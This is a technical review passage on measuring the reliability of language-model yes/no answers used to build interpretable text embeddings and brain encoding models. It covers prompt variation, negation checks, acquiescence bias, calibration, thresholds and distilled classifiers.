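Nakamura and colleagues measured which parts of a prompt bring a model's answers closer to human ones. They switched six components on and off to make 64 prompts per task. Rules for classifying cases raised average agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points, while a definition of the topic raised it by only 0.6 points. This suggests that prompt writers should focus on borderline cases, such as whether an unnamed kitchen counts as a location, rather than on a general definition of a location. In a separate test, clarifying a vague set of instructions also raised agreement among the humans.

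Answers that flip between the same 64 prompts can help to locate vague texts, though not with every model. With Llama 3.1 8B, in the studies where human coders were more reliable, two randomly chosen prompts produced different answers about 8 per cent of the time on texts the coders agreed about and 18 per cent of the time on texts they disagreed about. With Mistral 7B, the rates were 19 and 17 per cent, so its flips were little help in identifying the texts people found difficult.

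### Negation and the tendency to say yes

Another test is to negate the question. For every window, "Does the text mention a specific location?" and "Is the text free of any mention of a specific location?" should get opposite answers. If both answers are yes or both are no, exactly one of them is wrong.

The two kinds of contradiction need separate counts, because their difference measures a lean. If $Q$ is the question and $\bar{Q}$ its negation, then

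$$P(\text{yes to both}) - P(\text{no to both}) = P(\text{yes to } Q) + P(\text{yes to } \bar{Q}) - 1$$

Suppose the model answers yes to a question on 120 of 1,000 windows and yes to its negation on 850. The yeses total 970, which is 30 fewer than the number of windows, so the model answered no to both on 30 more windows than it answered yes to both. These totals don't determine the number of contradictions. There could be 30, all double noes, or 90, with 30 double yeses and 60 double noes.

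Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they're given, by roughly 10 per cent according to one estimate. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 for the same tendency, using binary questions about legal texts. He first offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and then turned the first option into a yes/no question. In English, all five models chose the first option less often in the yes/no version. Braun concludes that they lean towards "no", regardless of whether "no" means agreement. He found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

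His counts can also be used for the contradiction test because, for each of 3,394 English items, he asked both whether the model agreed with a statement and whether it disagreed. The formula gives the last column below.

| Model | Yes to "do you agree" | Yes to "do you disagree" | Double yeses minus double noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +889 (26%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +682 (20%) |
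| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +952 (28%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +1,020 (30%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −59 (−2%) |

Four of the five models answered "yes" to both questions on at least a fifth of the items, which doesn't fit well with a general tendency to answer "no". In the "disagree" form, "no" means choosing the first option, and every model answered "no" less often than it had chosen the first option by name. So both forms moved answers away from the first option. One possible reason is that the two-option prompt always listed that option first, and models may favour whatever comes first.

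Some of the contradictions may come from difficulty with the word "disagree" rather than a bias toward answering "yes". But a model that simply missed the prefix would say "yes" about equally often to the "agree" and "disagree" forms, and Llama 3.3 70B said it more than twice as often to the "disagree" form. The results make it unsafe to assume a bias toward either "yes" or "no". Researchers have to measure it for the specific answering model and questions, and newer models may differ.

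A model can give a high share of yes answers because it is biased toward yes or because the questions are too generic. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, say that many questions written in the style of QA-Emb get a yes for text after text because they are too generic. One can separate the two causes by adding questions whose answer is certainly no and counting the yeses. For example, a question could ask whether a window of text mentions a submarine when no word in it could refer to one.

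### QA-Emb's two prompts

Benara and colleagues used two prompts to get the answers. The standard prompt is:

> Input text: {example}
> Question: {question}
> Answer with yes or no, then give an explanation.

The few-shot prompt starts with five worked examples and then continues:

> Input text: {example}
> Question: {question}
> Answer with Yes or No.

The few-shot examples are lower-case fragments of about ten words, like the podcast windows. Two have the answer yes and three have the answer no. One labels "i felt like a fly on the wall" as figurative language, so it also helps define the term. A test of the examples should change their order and the balance of yes and no, then record the flip rate and the change in the share of yes answers. If that share follows the balance of the examples, the answerer is partly copying them.

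The standard prompt asks for an explanation after the answer. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation can't improve the answer, although the request for one might affect it. Benara and colleagues note that the method needs only one generated token per question, so the explanation can be left out. Reasoning written before the answer, by contrast, can change it. Nakamura and colleagues found that a cue to reason step by step raised agreement with human coders by about 0.6 percentage points on average across seven fairly small models. An explanation after the answer can still help a researcher who reads it. In the cases Mamaev and colleagues describe where a change of definition turned a yes into a no, the models cited the clause responsible when explaining their answers.

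The two QA-Emb prompts differ in the examples and in the request for an explanation, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two differences. Separating them would take four prompts, covering every combination of with or without examples and with or without a request for an explanation.

### Several questions or texts in one prompt

Asking 674 questions one at a time is slow. Sun and colleagues put up to 20 questions about a text into one prompt and have the model return a numbered list, which would cut 674 calls per window to 34. But the model then generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, and if it skips a number, every later answer can end up in the wrong column.

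Researchers can test whether the other questions in a list affect an answer by asking the same question alone and at the beginning, middle and end of the list, then comparing how often the answer flips at each position. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) uses this design on eight commercial models and human-labelled tweets. It also controls for prompt length, because a longer prompt could change the answers even if the other questions had no influence.

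Putting several texts into one prompt carries a similar risk. Mamaev and colleagues sent Sonnet up to 50 texts at a time. With one definition of fake news, it labelled every text in four of twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "exclude", so the 600 labels were in effect 12 observations. When they sent one of those four batches again, all 50 labels changed. The study's highest flip rate between paraphrases, 22.2 per cent, comes entirely from those four batches. If the batches were consecutive windows from a story, such a mistake would change the answers for a whole stretch of the brain recording.

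### Turning a reply into a yes or no

Models don't always reply with a single word, so a program has to extract the answer. This is a small problem when the instructions are clear. In Braun's experiment, 99.4 per cent of the replies to yes/no questions contained only the answer.

Free-form replies are riskier to score than constrained ones. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, let models answer more freely and took the first match from lists of positive and negative phrases, both of which include "possible". If nothing matched, they recorded "none" and counted the answer as wrong. Llama 2 scored between 8 and 10 per cent on one set of yes/no questions, far below chance. Most of its replies probably could not be parsed, so the score is weak evidence of whether it knew the answers.

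Evaluators can test how much the extraction rule matters by saving the raw replies, applying two rules to them and reporting how often the results disagree and how many replies yield no answer under either rule. These unreadable replies should count as missing. If 5 per cent of replies are unreadable and a program records them as zeros, a sensitivity of 90 per cent drops to 85.5 per cent, assuming that the failures are unrelated to the answer. Evaluators can also skip the reply and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", but this requires a threshold.

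### What the two location questions show

QA-Emb's two location questions, one worded with "mention" and the other with "reference", have almost the same average absolute weight (0.547 and 0.545 relative to the top question). This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that the answerer treats the two questions alike.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two columns of answers and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights in one voxel. Their joint contribution is

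$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}(x_1+x_2) + \frac{w_1-w_2}{2}(x_1-x_2)$$

If the answers nearly always match, $x_1 - x_2$ is nearly always zero. The data then barely constrain $w_1 - w_2$, and the ridge penalty pulls it towards zero. Nearly identical columns therefore get nearly identical weights, as observed.

Similar average absolute weights don't show that two columns are related. Unrelated columns can have the same average by coincidence, with large weights in different voxels or with opposite signs. For example, the question about whether the text describes a relationship between people (0.924) and the one about specific objects (0.900) are fairly close in importance, but that is no reason to think they have the same answers. The two location columns have different average weights, so they aren't identical, since ridge regression would have given identical columns exactly equal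 weights. Both were kept when the questions were selected, but this is weak evidence that their answers differ, because an elastic net tends to keep groups of correlated predictors together.

None of this gives a flip rate, let alone an error rate. But the flip rate would be easy to calculate by comparing the answers to both questions, which already exist for every window.

The 29 questions allow other tests that need no extra data. A window that includes "dialogue between characters" also includes "dialogue", and one that references "a specific time or date" also mentions time. Answering yes to the narrower question and no to the broader one is therefore a contradiction. Mamaev and colleagues ran such a check with two definitions of assassination, one of which also required that the victim died. Depending on the model, between 4.5 and 9.6 per cent of the texts labelled as meeting the stricter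 definition were labelled as not meeting the looser one.

### Similar prediction scores

Benara and colleagues also compared answerers and prompts by how well the resulting answers predict brain responses. With all 674 questions, the average correlations on the test stories were:

| Participant | Ensemble | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 8B, few-shot | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
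| S02 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.108 |
| S03 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| Average | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.105 |

Mistral scores lowest in every participant. The few-shot examples help slightly in two participants and make no difference in the third. The ensemble, which averages the answers from the two models and prompts, has the highest average score. Dropping 156 questions lowers its average only to 0.115, so the score isn't very sensitive to the question set either.

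These scores say almost nothing about whether the answers agree. Imagine an answerer that gets the location question backwards on every window. Its column is $1 - a$ where the correct one is $a$, and since

$$b + w a = (b + w) - w(1 - a)$$

the regression makes exactly the same predictions by reversing the sign of the weight and adjusting the baseline. The penalty doesn't change, because it depends on $w^2$. The flip rate between the two answerers is 100 per cent and the prediction scores are identical, but the map for locations is inverted.

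Real disagreements are less tidy, but several things hide them. With hundreds of overlapping questions, other columns can make up for errors in one, and resampling the answers to the scanner's timing blends neighbouring windows. The correlations are also so low that very different predictions can score equally well. If two sets of predictions each correlate at 0.116 with a voxel's response, the correlation between them can be as low as $2 \times 0.116^2 - 1 = -0.97$. A comparison of answerers should therefore report the flip rate and kappa for each question, and whether the weight maps agree.

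### Combining wordings or models

If no single prompt is reliable, researchers can use several and take the average or majority result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the number of prompts, models and repeated runs in advance. In its demonstrations, choices such as phrasing and model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points, though this range does not isolate the effect of wording.

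Combining answers from several wordings of a question improves consistency more than accuracy. Suppose each wording gets 10 per cent of windows wrong. On 6 per cent of windows every wording fails, and on the rest the mistakes are independent. The answers from two wordings then differ on 7.7 per cent of windows, while two majority votes, each over three wordings, differ on only 1.0 per cent. But the error rate falls only from 10 to 6.5 per cent, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that occurs with every wording. Liu's results follow this pattern. In the question-sorting task, majority votes over ten prompts reduced the variation between prompts by 90 per cent and raised accuracy by about 9 per cent.

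A majority vote can combine one model's answers to several interpretations of a question, or several models' answers to the same interpretation. Rosales and Miret compared the two methods on three sets of yes/no questions. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question, six GPT and Llama models answered them, and each vote combined three answers. On average, voting over interpretations did 1.4 points worse than the best single interpretation for the GPT models and 11.1 points better for the Llama models. Voting over models did worse than the best single model, by 3.7 points for GPT and 10.5 for Llama. Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model.

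The comparison with the best member makes the method look better than it is, because many of the members were poor. Voting over interpretations was more accurate than asking the original question once in only nine of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4, it lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The prompt for the interpreted questions also included an instruction to add relevant facts before answering, which may account for part of the gains. The models are also old, and they answered questions about general knowledge and medical research, which is a different task from describing a text.

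Averaging answers across wordings raises a further problem in interpretability research, because rewording a question may change its meaning. If one version asks about named places and another about any setting, the average of their answers measures neither, and a weight on that average has no clear interpretation. Using paraphrases that keep the meaning avoids this problem, as does asking several models the same question.

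Combining models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across models raised Krippendorff's alpha with individual human coders by 0.07 on average, compared with the typical single model. A majority vote across the humans raised agreement by 0.08. They add that a majority vote can overrule a defensible minority reading. An average like QA-Emb's preserves some of the disagreement, since a window on which the models split gets a value between 0 and 1. But when all the models mistake chemistry for mathematics, the average is 1, with no sign of the error.

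## Calibration of the answer probabilities and the choice of threshold

Before a language model writes "yes", it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The written answer is the same whether "yes" had a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. Researchers who record the probability can see which answers were close and decide how probable a "yes" must be to count. Both uses call for *calibration*, a match between the probabilities and what turns out to be true. If a model gives 200 windows a 30 per cent probability of mentioning a location, about 60 of them should mention one.

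### Obtaining a probability of yes

The most direct method is to read the model's probabilities at the position where the answer starts. An answer can take several forms there, such as "Yes" and "yes", so researchers add up the forms of each answer and normalise:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives yes a probability of 0.45 and no a probability of 0.30, then $p$ is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The normalisation discards the probability of every other reply, which here totals 0.25. This is usually harmless, but a model about to write "Unclear" might give yes 0.02 and no 0.01, and $p$ would then be 0.67. Saving the total probability of yes and no alongside $p$ makes it possible to identify these cases.

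The probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt. They used general-knowledge questions and five open models, including versions of the two behind QA-Emb. The models gave their own answers an average probability of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced those answers. The chance that a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one also rose, from 57 to 76 per cent. Normalising over yes and no should remove part of this effect, since it excludes the other ways a reply could begin. Even so, it is safest to take the probability from the prompt that produces the answers.

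A researcher without access to the probabilities can ask the same question several times and take the share of yes answers. For one-word answers at temperature 1, this share approaches $p$ as the number of runs grows, but sampling is slow and noisy. With ten runs and a true $p$ of 0.3, the standard error is 0.14. Ten runs of QA-Emb's 674 questions would take more than a billion answers.

The simplest option is to ask the model how confident it is. If it answers "no" and states 90 per cent confidence, $p$ is 0.10. This works with any interface, but the model generates the number as text, and it may not match the underlying probabilities. Where those probabilities are available, they can be combined with the stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin its confidence with "0." and then averages over the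 ten possible next digits, weighting each by its probability and using the midpoint of its range, so a 7 counts as 0.75. If 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.80.

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers who report calibration therefore have to say which one they measured.

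### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

Users of commercial models often have no choice of method. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran 19 current language models through online interfaces. They couldn't get usable token probabilities from any of them, so they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead. They also tested Jev, a "decision model" released in September 2026, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

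Reasoning causes a different problem, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be yes", the next "yes" is almost certain, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports encountering this bias in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) works around it by interrupting the reasoning at 95 per cent of its length, asking for a one-token answer and reading the probabilities there. This probably removes only some of the bias, since the model may already have settled on an answer by then.

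Asking for the model's confidence before it starts reasoning avoids the problem but measures something else. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right.

Sampling several complete replies, including the reasoning, shows how often different lines of reasoning reach the same answer. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), agreement among five samples gave confidence values from 0.14 to 0.75, while scores based on token probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. The agreement scores were still of limited use for calibration. For simple questions about ten-word windows, turning the reasoning off may be better if a check against human answers shows that accuracy doesn't drop.

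### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort the windows into bins by the model's probability of yes and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of windows for which people said yes. The table uses invented numbers for the location question, with 100 locations in 1,000 windows.

| Probability of yes | Windows | Average probability | With a location | Observed share | Gap |
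|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the average probability, with one point per bin. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all five points lie below it because the model overestimates the chance of a location in every bin.

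The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of windows in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \left|\bar{t}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of windows in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average probability and $\bar{t}_b$ the observed share. In the example it comes to 0.113. The 700 easy windows in the lowest bin keep it that low; among the windows that the model rates above 0.2, the average gap is 0.28.

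A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. One that gave every window a probability of 0.10 would have an ECE of zero and couldn't tell any window from any other. The *Brier score* penalises this as well. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the true answer $t_i$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant model scores 0.090, and the model in the table scores 0.082 if each window has its bin's average probability. The improvement is small because the model's overestimates cancel out nearly all the benefit of its ranking.

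### Errors that cancel out

Pooling all the questions in a set can hide poor calibration on individual questions. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for 500 windows on the location question and for 500 on the skepticism question. If the correct answer is yes for 10 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, the overall share is 30 per cent and the pooled calibration is perfect, even though both columns of the answer matrix are off by 20 points, in opposite directions.

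Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues construct a similar case in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024). A model always states 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but it is right 65 per cent of the time on one group of questions and 95 per cent on the other. They propose measuring calibration within each group. In an interpretability study, it is natural to group the answers by question.

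Pooling yes and no answers to a single question is just as misleading. Most research on language model calibration measures whether *confidence in the answer* matches accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 windows, 90 per cent of all answers were correct, but only half of the yes answers were. If the model had stated 90 per cent confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated by this measure, but the same statements converted to probabilities of yes would have an ECE of 0.144. For a rare property, reports should therefore give the calibration of the yes probability.

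### How well current models do

Ibrahim and Zaki's recent study of text annotation compares the models' answers with published human labels on 18 tasks, such as sorting texts by emotion, politeness or ideology. The table shows medians over the 15 tasks that the researchers reserved for the main comparison.

| Model | ECE | Items with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
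| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was highly confident about most items and wrong on more than a third of them. Three Claude models (the third is Fable 5.1, at 0.073) did much better, even though they only stated their confidence as a number. This was better than earlier research suggested. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that the confidence stated by models trained with reinforcement learning is usually less accurate than their token probabilities. That may still be true of most models, but these results show exceptions.

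The ranking of the top models depends partly on how the items are binned. When Ibrahim and Zaki used bins with equal numbers of items instead of equal widths, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, while Opus 5 stayed ahead. Missing confidence values also complicate the comparison, since DeepSeek V3.2 gave none for 55 per cent of items.

Calibration can differ more between tasks than between models. Jev had an ECE of 0.063 on recognising features of Indian English, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. Its ECE was 0.538 on rating empathy in conversations between people seeking and offering support. It gave 78 per cent of those items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got 62 per cent of them wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend a small human-labelled sample for each concept. The same advice applies to each question in a question set, especially because these tasks measured confidence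 in the answer and used texts longer than ten-word windows.

### Choosing a threshold

To turn a probability into a yes or no, researchers set a threshold $\tau$ and record a yes whenever $p > \tau$. Lowering it finds more of the true yes cases, which raises sensitivity, but also lets in more false ones, which lowers specificity. For the invented location data:

| Threshold | Yes answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct yes answers | Correlation with the truth |
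|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 93% | 77% | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 85% | 87% | 43% | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 73% | 93% | 52% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 52% | 97% | 65% | 0.54 |

The best threshold depends on the criterion. A threshold of 0.8 gives the fewest mistakes (76), 0.6 gives the highest correlation with the truth, and 0.4 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. If the probabilities were calibrated, the default of 0.5 would minimise the number of mistakes, but this model overestimates them so much that 0.5 is too low.

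Oda and colleagues tested how the threshold affects text embeddings built from yes/no answers. On all three tasks (sentence similarity, clustering and retrieval), performance peaked at a threshold of around 0.3 and declined gradually above it. At 0.7, the answer to the narrower questions was no for most texts, so those answers carried little information. But the researchers warn that a very low threshold produces yes answers that a human reader would reject.

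These results are compatible because the tasks reward any information that two texts share. Two passages that each have a 35 per cent probability of being about health probably have something in common, such as a mention of food or sport, so counting both as yes helps to match them. A person might still say that neither is about health. The same problem occurs at a threshold of 0.5. In Oda and colleagues' own example, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" gets a yes when the question is whether the text is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework.

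The same could happen in an encoding model. With a threshold of 0.2, the location column contains 93 windows with a location and 207 without. If many of the 207 describe journeys or scenery, the column might predict a voxel better than the correct answers would, but the label "location" would no longer describe the column. Choosing the threshold by prediction score can therefore make the explanation worse. Oda and colleagues report no comparison with human answers at different thresholds, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

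Their value of 0.3 also doesn't mean a 30 per cent chance of yes. The probabilities come from small classifiers trained to reproduce a language model's answers, and half of each classifier's training texts came from the group of texts that its question was written to describe. A yes was probably far more common among them than in ordinary text. If prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the yes and no texts otherwise stay alike, the odds change by a fixed factor:

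$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a probability of 0.3 is correct at 50 per cent prevalence, the correct probability at 5 per cent prevalence is about 0.02. A threshold chosen on one collection of texts may therefore be far too low or too high for another.

Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answer when its confidence was at least 0.8 and otherwise asked Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination had a median accuracy of 67.4 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for Gemini alone, and cost 56 per cent as much. A study could similarly send the uncertain windows to human annotators.

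### Keeping the probabilities

An encoding model doesn't need a threshold, because a regression can use any number between 0 and 1 as a predictor. In the location example, the raw probabilities have a correlation of 0.60 with the truth, slightly higher than the answers have at any of the four thresholds.

Calibration gives a further reason to keep them. Suppose a voxel's response depends on the true answer $t$ with weight $w$, and is otherwise unrelated to $p$. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average of $t$ among windows with probability $p$ is $p$ itself, so

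$$E[y \mid p] = b + w\,E[t \mid p] = b + w\,p$$

and an ordinary regression on $p$ recovers the correct weight. With a true weight of 0.5, the invented data give 0.50 for calibrated probabilities, 0.31 for the raw ones and 0.24 for yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.6. A ridge penalty would shrink all three.

When the regression includes many questions, the location probabilities must also be calibrated among windows that have the same values on the other questions, such as those that probably contain dialogue. Calibrating each question separately is a good start but doesn't achieve this. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) develops calibration guarantees for overlapping groups.

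The most direct comparison of probabilities with rounded answers comes from social science. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability that each news sentence, online comment or protest event belonged to each category. They rounded each reply to its most probable category, so both versions came from the same judgment. They then used each version as the outcome of a regression, for example to estimate whether partisan news outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones, and compared the coefficients with those from human labels.

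Regressions that used the probabilities directly gave more accurate coefficients than those that used rounded answers in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen on news sentences, the typical error was 16.8 percentage points with probabilities and 12.3 with rounded answers. When Wang and Li added a small sample of human labels to correct the regression, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in all nine combinations, reducing the error by 3.4 to 20.8 per cent with one correction method and by 0.6 to 4.1 per cent with a more elaborate one.

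The probabilities helped because they contained information that the rounded answers did not. Among news sentences that a model labelled factual, those with higher probabilities generally had more human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled mixed. In a simulation where the probabilities added no information to the rounded answers, they gave no advantage under the more elaborate correction.

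Wang and Li's design, in which the model's answer is the outcome, resembles a probe more than an encoding model. Their results support saving the probabilities for both kinds of model, since anyone can round them later, but don't support treating raw probabilities as more accurate measurements than yes/no answers.

### Recalibrating with human labels

A small set of human answers can correct the probabilities. The simplest method, *histogram binning*, replaces each probability with the observed share of yes answers in its bin. In the location example, 0.95 becomes 0.65 and 0.50 becomes 0.20. The Brier score on the same windows falls from 0.082 to 0.056. An unbiased evaluation needs other windows, because the correction fits some of the noise in the sample used to fit it.

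Manggala and colleagues suggest about 50 labelled items per bin. As with yes and no answers, it is better to draw windows from each bin separately. Five bins would require 250 human answers per question, or 8,750 for a set of 35 questions, not counting second labels for the same window. It is better to label more than 50 windows in the lowest bin, because even if those 50 contained no locations, there could still be up to about 42 in all 700 windows.

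With fewer labels, researchers can fit a smooth curve instead:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is *Platt scaling*. *Temperature scaling* is the special case with $\alpha = 0$, which moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. It can't correct a model that leans towards yes, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged, whereas the location example requires changing it to 0.20. For question sets with many rare properties, $\alpha$ is probably the more important of the two numbers. For small groups of questions, where binning alone can overfit, Manggala and colleagues first fit a curve and then bin its output.

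As long as $\beta$ is positive, the curve doesn't change the order of the windows, so any threshold on the new probabilities selects the same windows as some threshold on the old ones. Recalibration improves the probabilities and makes a threshold easier to choose, but it can't separate locations from scenery if the model gives both the same probability.

Even a crude correction can improve calibration. When Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a single temperature on three tasks and applied it to the other 15, several inexpensive language models became better calibrated than Jev. But recalibration wouldn't make confidence useful for telling right answers from wrong ones in a case like Jev's empathy ratings, where accuracy was 38 per cent on the high-confidence items and 37 per cent overall. A correct recalibration would give nearly every answer about the same low confidence.

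## Smaller models trained to imitate the answers

The tests so far cover setups in which a large language model answers every question about every text. Hardly anyone can afford that with thousands of questions and millions of texts. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost for MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million texts used to test search engines. Answering 10,000 questions about each text, with 20 questions per prompt, would take 4.4 billion model calls and cost about $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini or $7.3 million with GPT-4o.

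Their own system, CQG-MBQA, does the same job for about $41. About $31 buys 10 million answers from GPT-4o-mini, which serve as training data for a much smaller model. The remaining $10 pays for 126 hours on one inexpensive graphics card, where the small model is trained and then answers all the questions. A small model trained this way is a *distilled answerer*.

Brain studies have less need for distillation, because GPT-4o-mini could fill QA-Emb's matrix of 104 million answers for roughly 320 dollars, at 3.1 dollars per million answers. Benara and colleagues instead ran their models on their own hardware, and reproducing all the experiments in their paper takes about four days on 64 graphics processors. They tested distillation to reduce this computation, but their main results use the original answers.

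### Two designs

For QA-Emb, Benara and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than the LLaMA-3 8B it was trained to imitate. They gave it 674 output heads, one for each question. A head is a small final layer that turns the model's internal summary of a text into the probability that the answer is yes. The training answers came from LLaMA-3 8B with the few-shot prompt. The researchers trained on 123,203 ten-word windows and used another 30,801 from the same stories to decide when to stop training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa along with the heads so that its summary of a window could adapt to the questions. The finished model answers all 674 questions in one pass.

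CQG-MBQA trains a small classifier for each question and leaves its text encoder, UAE-Large-V1, unchanged. The encoder turns each text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and each classifier turns that embedding into a probability that the answer is yes. GPT-4o-mini provides about 1,000 training answers per question. Half are about texts from the cluster that the question was written to describe, 300 are about texts from neighbouring clusters, and 200 are about random texts. The encoder runs once per text regardless of the number of questions, so going from 2,000 to 10,000 questions increases the computing time for MS MARCO only from 48 to 90 hours. Oda and colleagues use the same design with only 100 training texts per question, and report no match rate for the resulting answers.

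A frozen encoder limits what the classifiers can learn. If the embeddings of two texts are nearly the same, every classifier gives them nearly the same answer, even when the language model would answer yes for one and no for the other. The size of this effect depends on the questions, but an example from recruitment suggests it can be large. Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals*, trained small models to reproduce a language model's judgments of how well a candidate fits a job on eight features, such as seniority and certifications. Always choosing the most common label matched 60.6 per cent of the judgments. Classifiers on a frozen encoder matched 76.0 per cent, and a version with an adapted encoder matched 88.6 per cent. The two versions may also differ in other parts of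 their training, so adapting the encoder may not account for the whole gain.

### Match rates and always answering no

CQG-MBQA reproduced 96 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers on texts held out from training. But GPT-4o-mini answered no to 846,089 of the 958,734 questions in this test, so always answering no would have matched 88 per cent. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on questions written in the style of QA-Emb.

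| Question set | Match | Always no | Original yes answers reproduced | Distilled yes answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 96% | 88% | 97% | 74% |
| QA-Emb style | 93% | 83% | 94% | 72% |

The classifiers are clearly better than always answering no, with a kappa of about 0.82 for CQG-MBQA. But they give too many yes answers. About a quarter of their yes answers were no in the original answers, and CQG-MBQA gives about 30 per cent more yes answers than GPT-4o-mini did.

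The training method explains the surplus. Because yes answers were scarce, Sun and colleagues gave each one about 7.5 times the weight of a no. A classifier that fits such data well doesn't output the probability $p$ that GPT-4o-mini says yes, but

$$p' = \frac{7.5\,p}{7.5\,p + (1-p)}$$

This exceeds 0.5 whenever $p$ is above 12 per cent. The default threshold therefore produces a yes for many texts to which GPT-4o-mini would probably have said no. Using the raw outputs as probabilities requires undoing the weighting first.

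The classifiers' extra yes answers could matter more in ordinary text, where yes may be rarer. Only 12 per cent of the answers in the test were yes, even though half of the texts came from the clusters that the questions were written to describe. If GPT-4o-mini said yes to 2 per cent of the texts in another collection, and the classifiers still said yes to 4.5 per cent of the texts where it said no, only about 30 per cent of the classifiers' yes answers would match its own. The true figure is probably higher, because the test deliberately included near misses from neighbouring clusters.

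QA-Emb's distilled model matched 88.5 per cent of LLaMA's answers on the 4,594 windows of the two test stories. Benara and colleagues don't report how many of LLaMA's answers were yes, which affects how to interpret the match rate. The next table shows what 88.5 per cent would mean at different shares of yes answers, assuming the distilled model answers yes as often as LLaMA does.

| LLaMA's yes answers | Always no | Kappa | Yes answers reproduced |
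|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.77 | 89% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.73 | 81% |
| 17% | 83% | 0.59 | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.36 | 43% |

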